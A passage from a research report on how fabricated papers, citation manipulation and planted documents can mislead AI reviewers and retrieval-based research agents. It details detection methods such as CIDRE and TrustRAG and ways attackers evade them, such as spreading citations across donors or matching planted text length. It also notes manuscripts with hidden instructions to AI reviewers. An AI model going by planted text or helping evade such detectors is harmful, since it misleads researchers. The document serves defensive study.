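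Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew integrity concerns rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional papers accepted may have been real ones that deserved it. o3 was best at detecting fabrication, with 67% accuracy, but it also flagged 45% of the real papers. The other two reviewers did no better than chance.

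Jiang and colleagues gave the reviewers only the paper, so the experiment tests deception in the paper under review, not in the literature around it. A reviewer with a search tool might notice that an improvement was far larger than anything other groups had reported. The improvement would be harder to recognize as unusual if the paper introduced a new problem, or if planted papers reported similar improvements. Authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, but these act on the judge directly rather than through the literature.

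The three reviewer models are now old, and newer ones can write excellent criticism. Wang and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review by 60.0% to 48.2% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported points. But good criticism protects the literature only if it affects the score. Wang and colleagues also cite Dycke and Gurevych (2026), who made 391 edits that broke the reasoning in published papers. These edits changed AI reviewers' scores no more than harmless edits did.

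An invented paper that passes review becomes a planted document in a venue that other evaluators trust. Wang and colleagues found separate evidence that AI-written material is entering the literature and that later systems retrieve papers and learn from reviews and citations. They found no case in which anyone had traced a particular paper into a later system and shown that it changed a verdict.

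### Testing a manipulated citation graph

No published experiment appears to have changed only the citation graph and then measured an AI judge's verdict, so it is still unknown whether false citations alone can change a verdict.

Researchers could settle this with an experiment on a private copy of a scholarly index, so that no false records reached the public one. They would give the same judge the same questions with five versions of the corpus.

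| Version | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Real | Real |
| Targeted citations | Real | Extra citations to chosen papers |
| Random citations | Real | As many extra citations, spread at random |
| Planted text | Real and false | Real |
| Both | Real and false | Extra citations to the false papers |

The version with random citations would show whether verdicts change when the citation graph is disturbed in any way. Comparing the last two versions would show how much citations add to the effect of false text. The judge should also do each task twice, with citation counts visible and hidden. If the citations changed verdicts even when the counts were hidden, they would be acting through the search ranking rather than through the judge's opinion of highly cited work.

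Verdicts on whether a claim is supported are the easiest to mark right or wrong, because researchers could choose claims that later replications had settled. To test verdicts on novelty, they could use some ideas with known earlier papers and some with none. Importance has no agreed answer, so the experiment could measure only how far the manipulation moved the judge's rating.

The number of questions the experiment needs depends on how inconsistent the judge is. The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested changed between 7% and 14% of their choices when given the same pair again. If 10% of verdicts change by chance, a standard calculation shows that the experiment needs nearly 700 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The number of added citations also matters because fifty or sixty are cheap to buy, while an effect that appeared only with thousands would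 worry few people outside the most competitive fields.

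## How citation manipulation has been detected

People have been detecting manipulated citations for almost 20 years, since long before AI judges existed. Much of the record comes from Journal Citation Reports, which publishes journals' impact factors each year. Clarivate, which took it over from Thomson Reuters in 2016, withholds a journal's impact factor when its citations look badly distorted, a practice it calls suppression.

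### The rules for suppression

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) describes a separate analysis for each kind of distortion. For self-citation, Clarivate ranks every journal in its subject category twice, with and without the journal's citations to itself, and looks for large changes in rank. It also checks what share of the citations each journal gives and receives are self-citations.

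To detect citation stacking, Clarivate looks for a donor journal that cites a recipient journal unusually often. It calculates how much of the recipient's impact factor comes from the donor, and how many of the donor's citations fall in the two years that count toward the impact factor. It also looks for individual articles in the donor that cite almost nothing but the recipient, as the review with 445 references to *Cell Transplantation* did. New journals are exempt from this rule because all of their papers are recent.

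Clarivate doesn't publish its exact cut-offs. It tells publishers about a suppression before the release and considers appeals only if they include data. Suppression lasts a year. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) that the company doesn't "presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing". Journals can still take suppression as an accusation. The president of the Serbian Genetics Society called the suppression of *Genetika* "truly devastating" and disputed that the journal had taken part in any stacking (Retraction Watch, *Truly devastating*, 2023).

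| Release | Journals suppressed | For self-citation | For stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 2020 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | not known | not known |
| 2022 | 3 | not known | not known |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2026 | 8 | not known | not known |

The 2018 figures come from The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) and the 2024 split from the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Nandita Quaderi, editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science index, gave the 2026 total in a July 2026 interview with *China Science Daily*. The 2026 release covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate (2026), so Clarivate suppressed about one journal in 2,800.

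The number of journals Clarivate suppresses each year is a poor measure of how much manipulation occurs, because Clarivate keeps changing how it tests journals and which ones it covers. In 2020 it began comparing each journal's self-citation with that of its subject category, and suppressed 33 journals. Its 2024 release added 7,200 journals from two other indexes, which the company gave as a reason for that year's rise in suppressions.

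Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives the evidence for suppressing each journal. *Media Education* supplied 92% of the citations in its own impact factor. The *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* supplied 64%, but its rank shifted more, by 43%. In the citation-stacking cases, *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations behind the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of those behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. More than 80% of each donor journal's citations to the recipient fell in the two years that count toward the impact factor. Clarivate suppressed the donors too, although the list shows no gain for them.

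Suppression removes only a journal's impact factor. The journal normally stays in Web of Science and its papers keep their citations, so an AI evaluator that looks up a paper's citation count gets the same number as before. Retraction does slightly more, because since 2025 Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor. The company told Retraction Watch (2025) that this change affected 1% of journals.

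### Dense groups in ordinary fields

Small fields are a problem for any rule of this kind. Suppose a subject has four journals of similar size, and each gets half of its citations from the other three in equal parts. Each journal then supplies about 17% of the citations to each of the others, the same share that *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied to its partner. When Clarivate suppressed three economic history journals in 2018, Phil Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that the case revealed more about the company's methods than about manipulation.

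Standard community detection software searches the whole citation graph for groups of journals that cite one another heavily, but the groups it finds are mostly research fields. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, tried three such programs on a graph of 48,821 journals and compared the results with 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports had suppressed for stacking. None of the detected communities matched a suppressed group. In the closest case, only 1.2% of the journals in the community belonged to the group. Limiting the communities to a handful of journals raised this to 8.7%.

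Treating those communities as suspect would flag crystallographers simply for citing other crystallography papers. A fairer test needs a null model that accounts for each journal's field and size.

### How CIDRE works

Kojaku and colleagues built an algorithm called CIDRE, short for "citation donors and recipients". For each year, it builds a graph in which the arrow from journal A to journal B is labelled with the number of times A's papers that year cited B's papers from the previous two years. These are the citations that count toward B's impact factor.

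The null model starts by sorting the journals into blocks that roughly correspond to research fields, using 20 years of citations. It then estimates how many citations A would give B if nothing but field and size mattered:

expected = F × (A's share of citations given by its field) × (B's share of citations received by its field)

F is the number of citations from journal A's field to journal B's field. Suppose A and B belong to the same small field, whose journals give 4,000 citations a year and receive 4,000. Of these, 3,200 stay inside the field, so F is 3,200. If A gives 300 citations (7.5% of the field's total) and B receives 200 (5%), the expected number from A to B is 3,200 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 12.

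Suppose that A actually cites B 60 times. CIDRE treats the count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. With a mean of 12, the chance of 60 or more citations is about 5 × 10⁻²³. If this were the only pair tested, 22 citations would be excessive at CIDRE's 1% level. The actual threshold is higher because CIDRE tests many pairs and corrects for those that would look excessive by chance.

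That tiny probability overstates the evidence of manipulation, because citations aren't independent events and one long review can contain all 60. The manipulation also inflates the expected figure, because the 60 citations are included in B's 200. Without the 48 extra citations, the expected figure would be about 9, so this second flaw makes CIDRE slightly too lenient.

More than half of all A's citations to B must also go to papers from the previous two years. The 60 citations meet this condition if A cites B 100 times in total, but not if it cites B 150 times.

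CIDRE then gives each journal two scores, counting only the excessive arrows inside the group it is examining:

donor score = (excessive citations the journal gives to the group) / (all citations it gives)

recipient score = (excessive citations the journal gets from the group) / (all citations it gets)

A's donor score is 60/300, or 20%, and B's recipient score is 60/200, or 30%. Once the flow from A to B counts as excessive, both scores include all 60 citations, even the 12 that were expected.

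The group initially contains every journal in the graph. CIDRE removes each journal whose two scores are both below 15%, recalculates its neighbours' scores, and repeats until no more can be removed. The remaining journals form separate clusters, each linked by excessive citations, and CIDRE reports every cluster with at least 50 citations between its members. A and B are both among the journals reported.

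A much larger donor could escape detection. If a journal that gives 1,000 citations sent the same 60 to B, and they still counted as excessive, the journal's donor score would be only 6%. CIDRE would remove the journal, which would reduce B's recipient score to zero. CIDRE would then remove B as well.

CIDRE can find one-way stacking, whereas the test by Fister and colleagues needs citations to run in both directions. CIDRE should also find the ring of three journals described earlier, in which each member got 150 of its 550 citations (27%) from another, provided the number expected under the null model is far lower.

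### What CIDRE found

CIDRE found 12 of the 22 suppressed groups at least once, 10 of them before Journal Citation Reports did. It flagged seven of the groups in multiple years before they were suppressed. No group reappeared more than a year after its suppression, which suggests that the penalty works on the journals that receive it.

The comparison isn't fully independent, because Kojaku and colleagues chose the 15% threshold using the suppressed journals, where every recipient had received at least that share of its citations from its donors. Even so, their method was much better than the community-detection programs at matching these small groups among almost 49,000 journals.

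Most of the groups CIDRE missed had relatively few citations in the database. The citation graph came from Microsoft Academic Graph, which sometimes lost citations, particularly from retracted papers. CIDRE missed one group because the two papers that supplied the suspicious citations had been retracted and were no longer in the database. When the team put the papers back, CIDRE found the group. Removing retracted papers from an index can therefore remove evidence of citation manipulation.

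CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that nobody had suppressed. In 93, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group, and in 19, a single paper or author received more than a fifth. Another 26 had at least one editor in common. The remaining 21 fitted none of these descriptions, and some of the 159 groups clearly had not manipulated citations.

| Field and year | What CIDRE picked up | What lay behind it |
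|---|---|---|
| Literature, 2016 | 110 citations from one article in the *Keats-Shelley Journal* | An annual bibliography, 40 of whose 42 pages are references |
| Crystallography, 2017 | 594 citations to one paper | The paper describes standard software, and two journals require users to cite it |
| Surgery, 2019 | 483 citations to one paper | The paper sets out reporting guidelines, and two journals require authors to cite it |
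| Mathematics, 2019 | 52 of one journal's 150 papers cite another journal | The two journals have the same chief editor |

Without the bibliography's citations, the impact factors of seven literary journals would fall by at least 57%. Although the bibliography isn't a citation cartel, it would mislead a reader who relied on those impact factors just as much as a cartel would.

The surgery case is harder to judge, because reporting guidelines are useful and it makes sense to ask authors to say which ones they followed. But the person who wrote the guidelines was an editor of both the journal that published them and one of the journals that required the citation, and those two journals had 79 editors in common. A new version of the guidelines also entered the impact factor's two-year window just as the old one left it.

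In the mathematics case, 107 of the 126 authors who cited the second journal had never cited it before. Someone may have asked them to cite it, but the first journal may also have recently moved into the second one's subject, so the next step would be to ask the authors. Checking authors' earlier citations is one of the few ways to find coerced citations without seeing the reviews.

Kojaku and colleagues say that CIDRE should support expert judgment, not replace it. They had to inspect the groups by hand, which was feasible for 184 groups of about four journals each. A graph of authors would be far larger. A review mill that spreads its requests over many journals might not appear in a graph of journals.

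### Abstracts that resemble retracted ones

A paper's wording can also reveal that it came from a paper mill. The classifier that Barnett's team used on cancer journals comes from *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, which Baptiste Scancar, Barnett and two colleagues published in the *BMJ* in January 2026. They reasoned that mills reuse templates, changing the gene or the cancer but keeping the surrounding sentences.

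The team collected 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database tags as paper-mill products, and the same number of presumably genuine papers for comparison. About a third of the comparison papers came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four leading journals, and most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. BERT, a fairly small language model, learned to distinguish the two sets using only titles and abstracts. It scores how closely each sentence resembles the retracted papers, then uses the average score to decide whether to flag the paper.

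On 551 papers outside its training data, the classifier classified 502 correctly (91%). It caught 239 of the 276 mill papers (87%) and wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 others (4%). On a second set, built from lists kept by experts in image manipulation, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 (1%). It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found misidentified cell lines or faulty gene sequences, although it had no information about those errors.

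Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share of each year's papers that it flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It flagged 2% of papers from the United States and 36% of papers from China.

The comparison papers made the test easier than the real task. A formulaic but honest study from an ordinary hospital has little in common with a paper in *Cell*, and the data used to develop the classifier included few such studies labelled as genuine. Only 101 of the comparison papers in that data came from mainland China.

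How often the classifier flags honest Chinese papers remains largely untested, which matters a great deal because two thirds of the papers it flags are Chinese. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that it doesn't seem to flag Chinese authors automatically, since 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But the 47% includes the comparison papers, very few of which were Chinese. The Chinese share of the mill papers must have been around 90% too, so the share among the missed papers is about what chance would produce.

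### How many flags are false

An accuracy of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the flagged papers come from mills. That depends on how common mill papers are. If p is their true share of the literature, s the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags, then

false share of flags = f(1 − p) / (s × p + f(1 − p))

In a set of 100,000 papers, 10% of them from mills, the classifier would catch 8,700 of the 10,000 mill papers. If it also flagged 4% of the 90,000 genuine papers, 3,600 of its 12,300 flags (29%) would be false. Scancar and colleagues also estimate about 30%. Other assumptions give very different results.

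| True share of mill papers | False share of flags if f = 1% | False share of flags if f = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 82% |
| 3% | 27% | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% |

The number of flags rules out some of these combinations. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills and f were 4%, the classifier would have flagged 12.3% of the literature, but it flagged 9.87%. If it catches 87% of mill papers everywhere, an f of 4% implies that about 7% of papers came from mills and that 38% of the flags, or roughly 98,000 papers, were false. An f of 1% implies that about 10% came from mills and that 9% of the flags, or roughly 24,000 papers, were false.

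Scancar and colleagues also cite an estimate that paper mills produce 3% of papers in biology and medicine. If that held for cancer research, the classifier would be wrongly flagging 7.5% of genuine papers, and almost three quarters of its flags would be false. They think the true share in cancer research is higher, and there are good reasons to agree, such as easily faked experiments and strong pressure to publish. But the classifier's results can't confirm this, because they are consistent with either a large number of mill papers or a high error rate on papers unlike those in the tests.

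Whether a flag's error rate is acceptable depends on how the flag is used. Accusing a named author on evidence that is wrong a third of the time would be indefensible, but it is reasonable to use that evidence to choose which manuscripts to read more carefully. Three journals from one large publisher are trying this. People make the final decisions, and the journals do not reject any manuscript because of the flag alone.

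### References to retracted papers

Since mills cite their own products, a retraction ought to cast doubt on the papers that cite the retracted one. The Feet of Clay Detector already searches for articles that cite retracted papers. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) tested how well such citations predict retraction. He took his retraction data from a copy of Retraction Watch's database dated 30 October 2026. He scored 10.5 million biomedical papers using only a January 2024 citation graph and the retractions dated up to the end of that month, then checked which of the papers were retracted later.

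Of the papers that cited one retracted paper, 0.27% were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. Some of that gap arises because journals retract in batches and papers in the same journal often cite each other. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still three times as high for those that cited one retracted paper.

A threefold difference is useful evidence about a group of papers but weak evidence about any one of them. Journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Many of the others were reviews, which cite so many papers that some are bound to be retracted. Excluding reviews raised the number to 22. Also, 84% of retracted papers had cited no retracted work, so a screen for such citations would have missed them.

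Low numbers like these partly reflect how slowly journals act. They retracted only 0.041% of the 10.5 million papers in those 33 months, while the *BMJ* classifier flagged almost 10% of cancer papers. Even if three quarters of its flags were wrong, journals would be retracting a tiny fraction of what the mills have published, so a paper may remain unretracted because nobody has checked it.

The sign that works best depends on timing. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, a journal's past retraction rate predicted retractions much better than its papers' references did. Journals retracted 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by that rate. From January 2024, after the wave, the same method found one retracted paper in 1,000.

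### What gave the known cases away

Clarivate and CIDRE search a whole database for excess citations. Readers found other schemes by noticing something odd and investigating it. Some of these signs would have been easier for a manipulator to remove than others.

| Sign | Example | Cheap to remove? |
|---|---|---|
| More citations than field and size explain | Journals suppressed for stacking | No |
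| Repeated wording | The review mill in gynaecological oncology | Yes |
| Many citations but few readers | Suspect papers in cancer journals | Probably |
| A researcher's citation alert | The reworded preprints on SSRN | Yes |

Excess citations are the hardest sign of manipulation to remove because they are what the manipulator wants, so they can only be spread across more donors. In the worked example, a cautious donor could give B 21 citations instead of the expected 12 and still pass the test. Supplying all 48 extra citations at nine per donor would take six donors. That would require either six editors, any of whom could reveal the scheme, or pressure on many more authors.

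Clarivate's stacking rule and CIDRE both concentrate on the two years that count toward the impact factor, and journals that want a higher impact factor can't avoid that window. A search tool that ranks papers by total citations gives every year equal weight, so a scheme to move papers up an AI evaluator's search results could cite older papers without affecting the impact factor. Neither test was designed to detect such a scheme.

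Repeated wording used to be a good sign of fakery because writing fresh text took work. LLMs can now easily word every fake review or abstract differently. This may already be affecting the cancer data, where the flagged share stopped rising after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may have changed their templates once AI arrived, though publishers' countermeasures or indexing delays could also explain it. The journals testing the classifier don't tell authors when it flags their papers, so that mills can't learn what to change.

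Manipulators could probably use automated visits to fake a paper's readership. They would find it harder to imitate the mix of universities, hospitals and countries that a widely read paper's readers come from, but only publishers and a few data companies hold records detailed enough to show the difference.

The citation alert worked mostly by luck, because a fake preprint cited the person whose work it had copied. Without that reference, there would have been no alert. The copying is harder to hide, because a reworded paper has to keep the technical terms that led the researchers to the originals.

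A mill can also check its reference lists against the public record of retractions before it publishes. But it can't know which of its own papers journals will retract later, and its published citations to them remain in print. Citations to retracted papers therefore become a more useful sign of manipulation over time, though they are little help to an evaluator reading recent papers.

Corpus poisoning leaves fewer of these signs than citation fraud. A planted document may have no citations to count, its wording is easy to vary, and if it wasn't copied from a real study, no original author will get an alert.

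## Detecting and limiting poisoning in retrieval systems

Because defenders against corpus poisoning have few citations to examine, they look mainly at a document's source, its text and the other documents that a search returns with it. They can check these when the document enters the corpus, when a search returns it, when the model reads it, when the model writes its conclusion, or after a user complains about the answer. A check at any of these points can also discard genuine papers, so its false positive rate matters as much as its success against attacks.

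### Which sources to admit

Filtering sources takes little work because the system checks each source once instead of for every query. It can block sites with user-written content or, like ScholarPeer, accept only leading conferences and arXiv. Either filter keeps out planted forum comments, but not a fake preprint or a paper-mill paper in a good venue. However, a tool can check whether a journal has since retracted a paper.

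The data for this check are good. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex included 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted.

Looking up whether a paper has been retracted is more reliable than asking a language model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model described at least 82% of them as not retracted, often because the abstract didn't mention a retraction. Training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that peS2o, a large training collection of papers, contains about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers searched for. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned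 the retraction.

Research tools differ in whether they use retraction data. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and cited five of the papers in a repeat of the test. Elicit said it removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted.

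Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, tested a wider range of tools on a single retracted paper about mentorship. Ai2 ScholarQA and the web research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity flagged the retraction, while scite's assistant and SciSpace summarised the paper without mentioning it. The problem persists. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that ChatGPT had recommended, as the most relevant evidence, a study of soy labels and taste that the journal had retracted in 2017.

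Even using retraction data perfectly would catch only papers that journals have already withdrawn. Journals now retract about two papers in 1,000 each year, a figure that the researcher Anton Sokolov calls a measure of "cleanup" in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

A stricter filter could also exclude papers that cite retracted work, but such citations are weak evidence against any one paper. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, this filter would have excluded about 320 papers for every one that a journal later retracted. Even among papers with five or more retracted references, journals later retracted only 0.76%.

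### Removing suspicious passages

A defence can compare the retrieved documents with one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this because planted texts written for the same question tend to be unusually similar. It divides the documents' embeddings into two clusters and removes a cluster that is suspiciously tight. It also measures shared wording to avoid removing genuine documents that happen to be grouped with one planted text.

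In a second stage, the language model writes down relevant information from its training. It compares this with the remaining documents, discards those that conflict or look malicious, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The table shows how often a small Llama 3.1 model gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions.

| Planted texts per question | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
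|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted text because there are no near-copies to group it with. The second stage handles most of these cases. The full system makes three model calls instead of one and takes about twice as long.

These results depend heavily on what the model learned in training. With five planted texts, enough to fill every place in the results, the system still answered 83% of the questions correctly. The planted texts could hardly have supplied those answers, so most presumably came from training. The same model answered 70% correctly with no documents. But its training would not have covered a newer topic, such as a battery coating invented last month.

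*CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional material that the model couldn't have learned in training. Even without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. An evaluator judging new research is in much the same position, since the documents are its only source for the answer.

Many published tests of such filters were also too easy. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 of them and found that at least eight used planted texts that repeated the user's question word for word, which genuine documents rarely do. Another five used texts that stood out for their length or repetition. A filter could score well on these tests by detecting those features, without using anything about the claim itself.

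When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's planted texts, the search still returned 93% of them for their target questions, and the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In a set of medical texts, TrustRAG's clustering stage initially caught every planted text, but it missed 82.7% after the researchers matched the planted texts' length to that of genuine documents.

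In the same medical test, their own experimental filter gave a planted text a higher suspicion score than a genuine one about 95% of the time. But it still let through 98.6% of the planted texts, because the scores had shifted relative to the cut-off for blocking documents. Reporting only how well the filter ranked documents would have hidden this failure.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many genuine documents the filter removed at the setting intended for deployment. Kumar and Sahaym measured this on four document collections, running everything on an ordinary processor.

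| Filter | What it looks for | Genuine documents removed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| RAGuard | Uneven text or unusual similarity to the query | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | A tight group of similar documents | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Consistency check | Documents that contradict the largest consistent group | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

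The perplexity filter almost never removed a genuine document, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's own texts, which are fluent. In science, honest papers often contradict one another, so the consistency check would tend to remove the minority view, which in Greenberg's study of muscle disease was the better-supported one.

A defence can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared each answer with and without a defence. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that endorsed the attacker's false answer from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model. The number that mentioned the false answer at all did not change, because TrustRAG removed it from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. In 14 of those 20 new cases, the response mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it.

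When Dahal and Xiong instructed the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They also tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage but none with five, probably because the planted passages no longer stood out from the rest.

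*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combining defences worked better than using single ones but didn't remove the risk.

### Reading documents separately

In an ordinary retrieval system, one persuasive false paper can affect how the model interprets the other documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer the question separately from each document and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short answers, one version collects the keywords from each answer, keeps those that recur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

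This design allows a guarantee that filters can't give. If one document in ten is planted, an attacker controls only one of the ten answers, and the researchers can work out every final answer that could result. They count a question as certified only if all of them are correct. RobustRAG certified up to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. In tests with actual attacks, it gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% for an undefended system in the worst cases.

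Estimates of the slowdown vary. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, because each call handles only one short passage. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 calls per question and measured a slowdown of 11 to 12 times, perhaps because they ran the calls one after another. Reading documents separately also makes it harder to combine facts from them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without an attack, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 71% to 54% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, and from 71% to 61% on Natural Questions.

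The guarantee fails when too many documents are planted. Suppose an evaluator reads ten papers on the battery coating separately and takes a vote on whether it doubles battery life. Three planted papers would lose the vote seven to three, but six would win it six to four. Xiang and colleagues state this limit, and the certified accuracy of their defense fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

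Three planted papers can also win the vote if some of the genuine papers don't address the question. RobustRAG ignores "I don't know" answers, so if five of the seven genuine papers measure cost or safety and not battery life, the planted papers win by three to two.

### Counting origins instead of papers

The six planted papers outnumber the four genuine ones only because the evaluator counts each as separate evidence. If it concludes from their shared authors, reused distinctive sentences and heavy citation of one another that the six have a single origin, it can count them once. The count is then four to one in favor of the genuine papers, provided that those four are independent of each other.

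This borrows cartel detection's central idea of looking for suspicious relationships between papers that may look normal individually. Like CIDRE, it needs a null model, which here estimates how much shared authorship, wording and citation to expect among honest papers on the subject.

Honest papers in a small field have a lot in common. Suppose instead that the six papers are honest and come from six of the dozen laboratories that work on this coating. They cite one another, share co-authors because people move between laboratories, and describe the same standard test in nearly the same words. But each laboratory made and tested its own batteries, so counting the six papers as one would discard five real experiments and reverse a correct verdict.

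A partial discount is less drastic. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, discusses a formula for the number of independent papers to which m related papers are equivalent:

effective number = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the papers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the papers are copies of each other. Bara shows that the formula is exact in a simple statistical model where every pair of papers is equally correlated.

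| ρ | Six related papers count as | Result against four independent papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | The six win |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | A tie |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | The four win |
| 1 | 1.0 | The four win |

Even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to cancel the majority's advantage. Honest laboratories that use the same test equipment could easily have errors that correlated, which would justify the discount. But if the evaluator assumes 0.3 when the true figure is 0.05, it wrongly rejects the finding of six papers.

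Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can reliably distinguish copies from independent agreement, because both can produce identical reports. He also ran more than 20,000 language model calls on artificial evidence. A method that treated the reports as independent became severely overconfident as the number from one source increased. Its range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report and 26.3% of the time with 32.

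Bara then tested a method that grouped similar reports. Varying how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. A method like this would merge reports from the six honest laboratories if they wrote alike, and could miss six planted papers that an LLM had written in different styles.

It is safer to check where the data came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model to trace each source's support for the main claim back to its origin, and passes a research agent's answer only if the sources have at least two separate origins. Reposts of one press release count as one origin, as do several analyses of the same dataset.

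This rule would treat the six honest laboratories fairly, since each ran its own tests. It would also catch the three research groups that unknowingly downloaded the same altered battery data. But it wouldn't catch six planted papers that each describe a different invented experiment, because they would appear to have six separate origins. To expose those, somebody would have to check that the experiments took place, by asking for raw data or contacting the laboratories.

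Provenance records, which document where a claim came from and who passed it on, could make some of this checking automatic. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts Islamic scholars' method of assessing the chain of people who transmitted a saying. The adapted method treats two sources as confirming each other only if their chains have nothing in common. In its strongest test of independence, which used physics textbooks with different authors and publishers, it recognised all 104 cases of agreement. This shows that the method can recognise genuine agreement, but not that it would reject agreement between sources with faked separate histories.

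AI research tools seem to make little use of such records so far. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) concludes from public descriptions of AI scientist systems that their developers don't yet treat provenance or retraction status as things to evaluate. None of the defences Kumar and Sahaym surveyed both kept a record of how trustworthy each source had proved and defined how to update it.

### False conclusions during long research

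A system can retrieve sensible sources and still go wrong when it combines them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* using MisKnow-Agent, which generates misleading documents. For each of 100 research tasks, it chose a false conclusion, wrote supporting documents in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing.

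Five language models with search tools then checked every document. If any of them judged its central claim to be real, MisKnow-Agent revised the document and submitted it again. People also checked that all the chosen conclusions were false. The final set had 5,933 documents.

Zhu and colleagues added documents from this set to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% failed when one was added. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

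Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them partway through, and 85.5% when they received them just before combining their findings. Agents that received the documents earlier could apparently still find contrary evidence in later searches, so the last documents to arrive need the most careful check.

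Documents were also more persuasive when presented as scholarship. The rate was 61.0% for documents written as papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents named a high-standing institution, but in only 8% when they named a low-standing one. This would be easy to exploit, because anyone can put an impressive institution's name on a web page.

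All five checking models had classified every document as misleading, and three of them also powered the agents. The same model could therefore recognise a misleading document when asked to check it but still accept its conclusion during a long research task. *DRNOISE* (2026) similarly found that agents often adopted a planted false answer on tasks they had solved without it.

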